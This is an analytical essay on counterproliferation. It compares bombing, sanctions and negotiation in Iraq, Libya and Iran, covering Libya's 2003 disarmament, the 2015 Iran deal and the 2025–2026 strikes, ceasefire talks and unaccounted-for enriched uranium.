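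After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq hid its nuclear programme. When the war over Kuwait began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). The shock of that discovery made American officials reluctant to believe, twelve years later, that Iraq had nothing left to hide.

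In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked another country's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. They found that both were more likely under three conditions, all of which Iraq met: the two countries had already fought each other, their foreign policies differed widely, and the country with the programme was highly autocratic.

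*Attacking the Atom* (2011) examines whether attacks on nuclear facilities worked. Its cases include the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway during the Second World War, Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s and Israel's destruction of the Syrian reactor in 2007. Some attacks delayed a programme, but the record gives little reason to expect that bombing alone will end one. There are few cases, and several took place during larger wars, so it is hard to separate the effect of the bombing from that of other events. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are hard to assess for the same reason.

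Iraq is the clearest case for comparing bombing with inspection. The air campaign of 1991 missed most of the nuclear programme, which inspectors later found and dismantled. The bombing of December 1998 hit suspected weapons sites in a country that had already disarmed, and left it without inspectors until November 2002.

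## Why did Libya disarm, and what did others learn from its fate?

On 19 December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longest-range missiles. The Bush administration now had a model of peaceful disarmament, which Iraq had failed to provide. Eight years later Libyan rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi after seven months of NATO bombing. By then officials in North Korea and Iran were citing Libya as a reason never to disarm.

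### What Libya had

Gaddafi began seeking a nuclear bomb in about 1970, soon after he took power. *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libyan chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, describes how his envoys tried to buy one from China, then from Pakistan and India. At first he wanted prestige and a match for Israel's arsenal. His reasons changed in April 1986, when American aircraft bombed Libya, including one of his homes, in reprisal for an attack on a Berlin nightclub. In 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking Libya if its missiles could reach New York.

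Libya had chemical weapons. In early 2004 it declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent, 1,390 tonnes of precursor chemicals and 3,563 empty aerial bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. It also had five Scud-C missiles with a range of 800 kilometres, and a production line for them that North Korea had helped set up. American officials had also accused Libya of working on biological weapons, but inspectors found no such programme.

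The nuclear programme was much further from producing a weapon. Libya's main supplier was A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who also sold centrifuge technology to North Korea. Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges and received two in 2000. Around the end of 2001 it paid Khan $100–200 million for a complete enrichment plant, which he was supposed to finish by June 2003. He also supplied several cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and drawings of a Chinese warhead. By 2002 Libya had one working group of nine centrifuges and two larger groups partly built, but it had tested its centrifuges only without uranium.

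Libya had plenty of money but few trained people. In 1986 it received a Japanese uranium conversion plant without assembly instructions, and did not assemble it until 1998. American intelligence thought in 2003 that Libya could build a warhead by 2007, but analysts later judged that this overestimated its abilities. The IAEA found no evidence that Libya had started to build one. Pauly points out that Libya's leaders still believed they were only a few years away. Gaddafi continued to say in 2009 that they had been close, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011). Most of what he gave up in 2003 was an expensive order that Khan had not yet delivered.

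### From Lockerbie to secret talks

For much of the 1980s and 1990s the United States wanted Gaddafi gone, which left him little reason to bargain over weapons. A senior Libyan official later told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had tried to offer up its nuclear programme before the United Nations imposed the Lockerbie sanctions in 1992, but had met with little enthusiasm.

By 1998 African and Arab governments were pressing to end those sanctions. That August the United States and Britain proposed trying the two Lockerbie suspects in the Netherlands. If Libya handed them over, the Security Council would suspend its sanctions, but American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Gaddafi could therefore settle the Lockerbie dispute without settling the one over weapons. He worried that the trial would be used to attack his government, so Kofi Annan, the United Nations secretary-general,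 passed on a promise that it would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime". The suspects arrived in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999.

Secret talks between the United States, Britain and Libya began the next month, with Martin Indyk leading the American side. In *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi's Hand*, Indyk (2004) says the Libyans offered at the outset to surrender their weapons of mass destruction programmes, so disarming them "did not require a war in Iraq". But the offer he details was to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and open Libya's facilities to inspection. He describes no comparable nuclear offer, and the following year Libya took delivery of its first advanced centrifuges.

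Washington didn't pursue the offer. It wanted compensation for the Lockerbie families first, and Indyk writes that the nuclear programme "barely existed" at the time. American officials suspended the talks in 2000 because they feared a leak during the presidential election, and the Bush administration resumed them in October 2001.

### Nine months in 2003

In early March 2003 Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. A British officer carried the message to Washington as the invasion of Iraq began.

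Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave the matter to their intelligence services and told hardly anyone else. Secretary of State Colin Powell did not hear of it until September. John Bolton, who had welcomed the end of the Agreed Framework, learned of the deal only around the time it was announced. The Israelis did not know either. Before the first meeting, at a Geneva hotel, a former Israeli prime minister walked into the breakfast room, and a British officer had to hurry to steer the Libyans to another floor.

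Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, draws on interviews with the negotiators and on his own time at the National Security Council. Meetings in April, May and August made no progress. The Libyans wanted a sign of good faith, and Stephen Kappes of the CIA told them they would get nothing until the United States could verify their disarmament. In September Gaddafi received Kappes and his British counterpart in an office that American bombs had struck in 1986. He ranted for almost fifteen minutes, then said he wanted to "clean the file", but he still denied having the weapons.

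On 3 October the German-owned ship BBC China, bound for Libya, docked at the Italian port of Taranto at the request of the American and British governments. Five containers of "used machine parts" held thousands of centrifuge components. Bolton planned a press conference, but the White House kept the seizure quiet, and intelligence officers showed the evidence to Kusa in private. Libya let in a team of American and British experts within two weeks.

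Libyan officials were still evasive about their nuclear work. In November Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan and the head of Libya's nuclear programme discussing centrifuges. According to a Libyan transcript that British journalists later found, Kappes remarked that in other circumstances Powell might have talked about it at the United Nations. He also passed on a message of friendship from Bush. When the experts returned for the first twelve days of December, the Libyans handed over the warhead drawings.

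American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December 2003. Three days later, in London, Libyan negotiators spent six hours resisting a statement that would name each kind of weapon. Gaddafi feared that he would seem to have surrendered, and that the United States would attack once he confessed. Blair telephoned him on 18 December and promised that the British and American governments would respond well to a clear statement. Libya's foreign minister read out the statement the next day.

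### What each side delivered

In January 2004 an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including the uranium hexafluoride. In March a ship took the missiles, the conversion plant and parts for thousands of centrifuges. Bulldozers crushed the empty bombs. Donald Mahley, who ran the removal, found that the Libyans, unlike the Iraqis, nearly always took his teams where they asked to go. In September an American official told Congress that verification was "essentially complete", and the IAEA finished its own investigation in 2008.

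Libya began receiving rewards in 1999. The first two listed here were for concessions over Lockerbie. Most of the dates are from the Arms Control Association.

| Date | What Libya received |
|---|---|
| April 1999 | Suspension of United Nations sanctions |
| September 2003 | Formal end of those sanctions, after Libya agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families |
| February 2004 | End of the American travel ban |
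| April 2004 | Permission for most trade with the United States |
| June 2004 | Direct diplomatic ties and an American liaison office |
| September 2004 | End of most remaining American sanctions; release of frozen assets |
| October 2004 | End of the European Union's arms embargo |
| May–June 2006 | Full diplomatic relations; removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism |
| June 2006 | A joint letter on peace and security with Britain |
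| October 2007 | Election to the Security Council |

The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya within nine months of the announcement. By contrast, it never opened the liaison office it had promised North Korea during the eight years of the Agreed Framework. But by late 2007 the Libyans were complaining of "unmet promises", according to the Arms Control Association's *Details Bedevil Libyan Grand Bargain*. In June 2007 they had cancelled an agreement with the United States on destroying their chemical weapons because they disliked its terms on liability, financing and ownership.

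### Fear, sanctions or a promise of survival?

Libya showed experts its warhead drawings before American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Vice President Cheney still credited the Iraq war with Libya's disarmament, saying in his speeches that Gaddafi came forward five days after the capture. By Pauly's account, the capture almost wrecked the deal, because Gaddafi then asked to postpone the announcement and wanted new assurances.

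The invasion of Iraq is harder to dismiss as a cause. Libya approached the British before the fighting began, but by then American troops were massing around Iraq. One American official told Jentleson and Whytock, for *Who “Won” Libya?*, that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had a "demonstration effect". Kappes also thought the quick defeat of the Taliban had deeply impressed the Libyans.

Fear had also pushed Gaddafi away from disarming. Libya's foreign minister recalled that in 2001 Bush sent a message through the Algerian president, warning that if Libya did not get rid of its weapons, he would destroy them "and destroy everything with no discussion". Around the end of that year Libya paid Khan for the enrichment plant. During the Iraq war Gaddafi told the same minister, "They implicated Saddam Hussein and they want to implicate us too." He concluded from Iraq that confessing might give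 Washington grounds for war. Libya conceded almost nothing in the five months after Baghdad fell in April 2003.

Gaddafi wanted a settlement because of years of sanctions. American firms had built much of Libya's oil industry, and without American parts its engineers were searching junkyards for equipment to recondition. In 2003 the country produced half as much oil as at its 1970s peak. Gaddafi had also survived a coup attempt in 1993 and an Islamist revolt that killed about 600 people between 1995 and 1998. When his officials quarrelled over whether to open the economy, he sided with those who wanted foreign investment.

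But sanctions alone can't explain why Gaddafi agreed to disarm in December 2003, because the pressure was easing by then. The United Nations had suspended its sanctions in 1999, and higher prices had roughly doubled Libya's oil income, from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year from 2000 to 2003.

Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force was a factor, though "probably not the most important one". They look for three things in a strategy of coercion: demands that stop short of overthrowing the government, rewards tied to concessions, and believable consequences for refusing. They also ask whether important people inside the target country would gain from a deal. Under Ronald Reagan, the United States bombed and sanctioned Libya but seemed to want Gaddafi removed, and Gaddafi could still contain his opponents at home. In the 1990s, the demands were more limited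 and the sanctions wider, but there were few rewards. All of these conditions were met only after 1999.

This fits the history well, but several of the elements changed at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. American threats were also most believable in the years when the diplomacy was at its best.

Pauly gives most weight to the promise that the regime would survive. The Libyans repeatedly asked whether Washington wanted to change their policy or their government. Saif al-Islam said that the discreet handling of the BBC China had persuaded his father that he was dealing with "friends and sincere people", though he had good reason to say so once relations had improved. The American negotiator William Burns had also been telling the Libyans since autumn 2001 that the United States had no interest in overthrowing Gaddafi, but they still bought the enrichment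 plant.

The seizure of the ship best fits the timing of Libya's decision. Before it, Libya had admitted nothing specific and refused inspections. Two weeks later the experts were in the country, and Libya admitted more with each new piece of evidence. Pauly sees the sharing of intelligence mainly as reassurance, since it showed the Libyans that a confession would reveal little the Americans did not already know. It was also a threat, because Gaddafi could no longer pretend that he had no programme, and Khan's network was plainly full of informers. Most likely, the economy and the fear of attack led him to negotiate, exposure forced him to choose between confessing and holding out, and assurances from Blair and Bush made confessing look safer.

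Iraq had been in a much worse position than Libya, because its confessions kept surprising the inspectors, which made them more suspicious. Libya's confessions mostly confirmed what American and British intelligence had already found.

### The war of 2011

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011, and his forces responded with gunfire. On 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American, British and French attacks began two days later. NATO kept bombing until rebels killed Gaddafi near Sirte on 20 October.

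*Lessons from Libya*, a Belfer Center brief based on an article by the political scientist Alan Kuperman, argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow Gaddafi, even if that meant more harm to Libyans, and that its action made the war about six times longer. The brief also says that the uprising was violent from the start and that Gaddafi did not target civilians. At the time, however, the Security Council condemned his forces for killing peaceful protesters. NATO's campaign helped the rebels win, whatever its original aim.

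That autumn the new government reported two stocks of chemical weapons that Gaddafi had never declared. They included several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which the American and British teams had missed in 2004. Almost half of the declared mustard agent was still in the country when the uprising began, because Libya had started destroying it only in October 2010. Neither side used chemical weapons in the war. The hidden munitions could not have deterred NATO, because NATO did not know they existed. The last of Libya's chemicals went to Germany in 2016, and in January 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed their destruction.

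A nuclear weapon might have kept NATO out, but Gaddafi probably could not have had one by 2011. The CIA was already closing in on Libya's supplier, Khan, who confessed in February 2004 to helping Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya would have lost his help with or without the deal, and its own scientists had struggled to assemble what they had bought. Gaddafi would also have risked an earlier attack if he had refused the deal in 2003.

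### Did the deal protect Gaddafi from an uprising?

One defence of the intervention is that nobody in 2003 promised to leave Gaddafi alone if his own people rose against him. Bush told his negotiators that a disarmed Libya could rejoin the "community of nations" and, by Tobey's account, promised no further concessions. When the Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact, the Americans and British told them to disarm first, and the United States never gave them a written guarantee. The 2011 war began with an uprising that had nothing to do with the weapons.

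This is a reasonable defence of the United States, though American negotiators had repeatedly told the Libyans that they were not seeking regime change. It is a weaker defence of Britain, because in their joint letter of 2006 Britain and Libya each promised not to use force against the other's territory or political independence. Pauly concludes that Britain broke this promise. Cebul and colleagues say that the United States "arguably" went back on its assurances too, and that qualified judgement seems about right.

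Even a sound defence of the intervention in Libya will not reassure other dictators, who have as much reason to fear a revolt as an invasion. A promise that lapses when the army starts shooting at protesters fails when the ruler most needs it. Whether Bush was sincere in 2003 hardly matters to him, since a different president ordered the intervention in 2011.

Barack Obama's advisers seem to have given the earlier disarmament bargain with Libya little thought. More than half a dozen participants told the New York Times that nobody in the Situation Room debated what message the war would send to other countries that Washington wanted to disarm. Obama recalls in his memoirs that a few younger staff worried that countries like Iran would decide they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on to supporting democracy in the region. The humanitarian arguments for intervening were strong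 and might well have prevailed anyway, but the United States damaged its reputation for restraint without weighing the value of that reputation.

### What North Korea and Iran said

Western governments had hoped that others would copy Libya. According to 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), a South Korean newspaper reported in February 2005 that the country's foreign minister, Ban Ki-moon, was going to ask Gaddafi to visit Pyongyang and persuade Kim Jong Il to give up his weapons. Gaddafi had told an African summit in 2004 that nuclear weapons made states less secure.

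On 22 March 2011, three days into the bombing of Libya, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that Libya's disarmament had "turned out to be a mode of aggression", according to *Koreans Say Libya Proves Need for Strong Defense* in the left-wing American newspaper Workers World. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Libya Model and What's Next North Korea* quotes him calling a country's own strength "the only way to keep the peace". On 21 March, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had mocked Gaddafi for handing over his nuclear facilities "like a child", according to PBS's *Operation Odyssey Dawn and a Nuclear Instruction Undone* (2011).

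38 North's article suggested that Pyongyang saw Libya's government as the third to fall after making military concessions to the West, following those of the Soviet Union and Iraq. Saddam had let inspectors search Iraq but was still overthrown. The article predicted that anyone in the North Korean elite who still favoured disarmament would now keep quiet.

Libya's fate probably did not change North Korea's mind. In October 2002, before the invasion of Iraq and well before Gaddafi disarmed, North Korea's chief negotiator had already compared his country's possible fate to that of Yugoslavia and the Taliban. By the time NATO bombed Libya, North Korea had tested two nuclear devices and told Hecker that it would not disarm alone. It defended this long-standing decision after its third test, in February 2013, when its news agency said that the "tragic consequences" in countries that gave up their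 programmes proved North Korea had been "very far-sighted", as TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs* reports.

Libya's example could have influenced Iran more than North Korea, because Iran had not yet built a weapon. Khamenei's speech shows that he found the example useful, but a leader who already distrusted Washington would have used it whatever he privately intended. Both countries kept bargaining after Gaddafi's death. North Korea agreed to another freeze four months later, although it soon broke the agreement, and Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015. Unlike Gaddafi, neither government agreed to hand over everything at the start.

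## Did sanctions and negotiation contain Iran's nuclear programme?

Unlike Libya under Gaddafi, Iran never gave up its nuclear plants. In 2015 it agreed to limit what they produced in return for sanctions relief, and for three and a half years it largely kept to the limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium almost to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. By December 2026, inspectors had not seen Iran's most highly enriched uranium for almost eighteen months.

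### A hidden plant and an early offer

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to enrich uranium for civilian use, but Iran had hidden nuclear work from the IAEA for eighteen years. When inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003, they found about 160 working centrifuges and underground halls big enough for about 50,000. Much of the technology came from A. Q. Khan, who was also supplying Libya.

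Iran has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped that programme in the autumn of 2003 because of international pressure. The invasion of Iraq probably contributed, but so did the exposure of Natanz, which made secret work riskier. Iran continued to enrich uranium, which could serve civilian or military purposes.

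In the spring of 2003 the Swiss ambassador in Tehran sent Washington what he described as an Iranian proposal for talks on every major dispute. The Bush administration didn't take it up, and it is still unclear how far Iran's leaders had approved it. Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran instead, and persuaded it to suspend enrichment while they talked. In March 2005 Iran offered to begin with about 3,000 centrifuges, turn their output into reactor fuel and accept closer inspection. The Europeans and Washington wanted it to give up enrichment altogether. The talks failed that August, as the hardliner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president, and Iran resumed enrichment early in 2006.

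Ten years later the same governments accepted 5,060 working centrifuges. The 2005 offer was weaker than the eventual deal because it would have let Iran expand after the first stage. But nobody tried to negotiate the expansion out of the offer, and by 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. This looks like the mistake Haun describes, in which a strong state demands more than the weaker one can accept.

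### An oil embargo run through banks

The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in July 2006, by fourteen votes to one. Between December 2006 and June 2010 it imposed four rounds of sanctions, mainly on nuclear and missile supplies, arms, and the people and companies involved. Russia and China would not agree to an embargo on oil, which brought in about four-fifths of Iran's export earnings.

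The United States had banned nearly all its own trade with Iran in 1995, so to add pressure it had to make other countries stop buying Iranian oil. Under a law of December 2011, a foreign bank that handled oil payments for Iran's central bank could lose its accounts in the United States. A bank in Seoul or Istanbul needs such an account to move dollars for any of its customers, and no Iranian business was worth losing it. A country could protect its banks by substantially cutting its purchases of Iranian oil every 180 days. These gradual cuts kept reducing Iran's sales while giving other producers time to replace the oil.

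The European Union, which had bought about a fifth of Iran's oil exports, stopped buying in July 2012. It also barred its insurers, which covered most of the world's tankers, from insuring Iranian cargoes. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, cut off about thirty Iranian banks. From February 2013, countries still buying Iranian oil had to keep their payments in accounts at home, and Iran could spend the money in each country on little except that country's goods.

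Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013. The economy shrank by about 9 per cent in two years, the currency lost more than half its value, and inflation passed 40 per cent. The sanctions exempted food and medicine, but many banks refused to handle payments for them, and Iranian patients went short of some drugs.

The programme grew throughout. Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges at the end of 2007 and more than doubled its total between late 2011 and late 2013, when sanctions were harshest. In 2009 Western governments revealed a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent. A computer virus, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly wrote, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and assassins killed at least four Iranian scientists, but neither held the programme back for long.

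The sanctions failed to stop enrichment, but relief from them was something valuable that Washington could offer. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman from 2012, and the Americans indicated that they might accept some enrichment. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions eased. An interim deal that November froze the main parts of the programme in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief.

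Supporters of sanctions credit the oil embargo with this, and the embargo clearly mattered to Rouhani's voters. But in the same period Washington dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium, and years of pressure without that concession had produced nothing. Nobody knows whether the concession would have worked without the embargo, though Iran's 2005 offer suggests it might have achieved something.

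### The terms of 2015

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. These were the plan's main limits.

| Subject | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 20% until the interim deal | 3.67% | 15 years |
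| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow | About 2,700 centrifuges | No uranium | 15 years |
| Arak heavy-water reactor | Design suited to making plutonium | New design; no reprocessing | 15 years for reprocessing |

The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear weapon. Breakout time does not include building the weapon itself, which would probably take at least several more months.

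Even reactor-grade uranium greatly shortens the breakout time. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, in every 1,000. If a plant could remove only the other atoms, it would have to take away about 809 of them to reach 3.67 per cent, which is reactor grade, leaving 7 in 191. Reaching 20 per cent would mean removing another 156, reaching 60 per cent another 23, and reaching 90 per cent, which is weapons grade, just 4 more. Real centrifuges waste some uranium-235, and their effort doesn't rise exactly in step with the atoms removed, but most of the work still comes at the beginning.

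In 2013 Iran had thousands of centrifuges and tonnes of partly enriched uranium to feed into them. The White House estimated that Iran's breakout time was two to three months and that the deal would extend it to at least a year. If inspectors needed a month to confirm a breakout, and other governments needed four more to agree on a response and carry it out, the whole process would take five months. That would be too slow without the deal, but fast enough with it.

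That reasoning covers only the plants that inspectors know about. To make a secret plant harder to supply, the deal let the IAEA monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines and mills for 25. If Iran objected to the agency visiting a suspicious site, the dispute had to be settled within 24 days. That might be long enough to clear away some papers or equipment, but traces of uranium are very hard to remove.

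Iran had to carry out its nuclear commitments before it got sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed about 13,000 centrifuges and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016. The European Union then lifted its oil embargo, and the United States suspended its penalties on foreign companies and banks for doing business with Iran, though it kept its own trade ban. Iran also regained access to about $100 billion held abroad, though the US Treasury estimated that it could use about half of that.

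### What would happen if someone broke the deal

If Iran cheated, United Nations sanctions could return quickly under a rule diplomats call "snapback". Any other party to the deal could complain to the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach. All the old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place. Russia or China could normally have protected Iran by vetoing sanctions, but under this rule a veto could only block the resolution that continued the relief, so the United States, Britain or France could use one to bring the sanctions back. The rule was due to expire in October 2025.

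This was a clever answer to half of the commitment problem, because the powers offering sanctions relief could count on being able to withdraw it.

Iran protected itself more crudely, by keeping its scientists and remaining plants and storing its surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal, so it could resume enrichment if the United States broke its word. Gaddafi had kept no such capacity. But Iran could punish an American breach only by enriching more, which would give its enemies a reason to attack.

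President Obama made the nuclear deal a political commitment rather than a binding treaty because the Senate would not have approved a treaty. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". European banks also saw this risk, and most of the big ones stayed away from Iran after 2016 because they feared American penalties. Iran therefore received less investment than it had expected.

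Another difficulty was that once the limits expired, the United States would face a richer Iran with a larger programme, and would have only Iran's promise not to build a bomb. But Iran would accept restrictions that no other member of the treaty faced only if they were temporary.

### Was it a good deal?

The deal's critics objected most to the dates on which its limits would expire. Obama himself said in April 2015 that after 13 to 15 years Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero. By then Iran would also have spent years developing better centrifuges with international approval. The deal did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah, and some of the money released could go to both. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told Congress that the deal would pave Iran's path to a bomb. The critics believed that a few more years of sanctions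 would have produced better terms.

The deal's defenders compared it with the realistic alternatives. Without it, Iran was two or three months from enough material for a bomb and was adding centrifuges. Air strikes might delay the programme for a few years but would probably end inspections. With the deal, the world could monitor Iran's activities for at least ten years, and could still bomb or sanction it later if it cheated. Iran also promised never to seek nuclear weapons.

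Events since 2016 support the deal's defenders on most of these points. Until the American withdrawal, the IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits on enrichment, though Iran twice slightly exceeded its heavy water allowance in 2016. In January 2018 Israel raided a Tehran warehouse and took a large archive of Iran's old weapons work. The archive showed that Iran had lied about its past, but not that it was breaking the 2015 limits.

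President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, then listed twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment and a withdrawal from Syria. This was what Iran's government had expected, because it feared that one concession would lead to demands for others. The renewed sanctions were as powerful as before, even though America's European allies opposed them. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to under half a million by 2020. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction. The three countries could neither make the United States keep the deal nor shield their own firms from its penalties.

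Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded them in steps from July 2019. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April.

| Date | Installed centrifuges | Highest enrichment | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | About 160 | None yet | Years |
| November 2013 | About 19,000 | 20% | 2–3 months |
| January 2016 to May 2018 | About 6,100 | 3.67% | About a year |
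| June 2025 | About 20,000 | 60% | Two weeks at most |
| Late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Critics reply, with some justification, that Iran took its boldest steps after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and that his administration let China buy more Iranian oil. But Iran first broke the limits while Trump's pressure was at its height, and its parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent in December 2020, days after an attack killed its leading nuclear scientist. The critics had predicted that Iran's breakout time would fall almost to zero by about 2030, but it did so several years earlier, without the deal.

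Biden tried to revive the agreement. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, which Biden had no power to give. The talks also stalled over other matters, including the IAEA's questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites, and had failed by the end of 2022. A reviewer in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, thought Trump's decision to leave had shown how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party.

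### Two attacks during negotiations

Trump began new talks with Iran in April 2025. American intelligence agencies had recently judged that Iran was not building a weapon, but Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons enriching uranium to 60 per cent. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, for the first time in twenty years. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. On 22 June American aircraft dropped their heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

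*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been working. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme.

In August 2025, weeks before the snapback rule expired, Britain, France and Germany used it to restore United Nations sanctions, which took effect again at the end of September. Russia and China could not block the move, as the rule's designers had intended. But both countries refused to recognise the restored sanctions, and Iran still did not admit inspectors to the bombed sites.

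Talks resumed in February 2026. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, attended the session of 17 February in Geneva and advised both sides on how to verify a deal, according to the IAEA (2026). Eleven days later the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American officials gave several reasons for the war, including regime change, Iran's killing of thousands of protesters that winter, and preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The last reason was hard to reconcile with Trump's earlier statement that the programme no longer existed.

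Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies around the Gulf, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. This caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. By November the Pentagon put the military cost of the war at $48.3 billion. Iran did this damage without a nuclear weapon. North Korea's artillery, also a non-nuclear threat, had deterred an attack in 1994, but Iran's threat to the strait did not prevent the war.

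On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the fighting. China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) summarises the Iranian text. Each side promised not to attack the other, and Iran again promised not to make or buy nuclear weapons. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to reach a final agreement, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium with inspectors watching, and the United States would lift all its sanctions. Until then Iran would leave its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions.

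Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that American officials described the sanctions terms more cautiously, saying the memorandum would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. Both versions let Iran sell oil immediately, and CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) confirms that exports could start on signing. This reversed the order of 2015, when Iran had to give up its uranium before it got relief. Washington was now offering relief to reopen a shipping route as well as to settle a nuclear dispute.

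The ceasefire broke down on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. By August two rounds of diplomacy had brought pauses in the fighting but no lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 2 November that talks were going on through mediators (CNA, *US signals progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*, 2026). In early December the talks were stalled, the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring.

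### The missing uranium

When the bombing began in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has said this would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but inspectors have not checked Iran's stock since the bombing began.

Before the strikes, inspectors regularly visited the plants at Natanz and Fordow (IAEA, 2024), although Iran had ended some of the extra monitoring agreed in 2015. Afterwards Iran let them back into many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025) but kept them out of the bombed ones. The war of February 2026 stopped all inspections. The IAEA (2026) said on 8 June that inspections had resumed the week before, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power station. Inspectors were there again in September. Bushehr is among the least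 worrying of Iran's nuclear sites because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent.

Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It told the IAEA about one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the bombing started. Diplomats think the plant is in a network of tunnels there. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

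Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much of the uranium survived, where it is, or whether Iran has working centrifuges to enrich it. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is so close to weapons grade that a small hidden plant could complete the enrichment in weeks, though no public evidence shows that Iran is doing this. The agency's reports also do not establish whether the new leadership wants a bomb. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that the fighting of 2026 also hit nuclear facilities, which makes the remaining stock even harder to trace.

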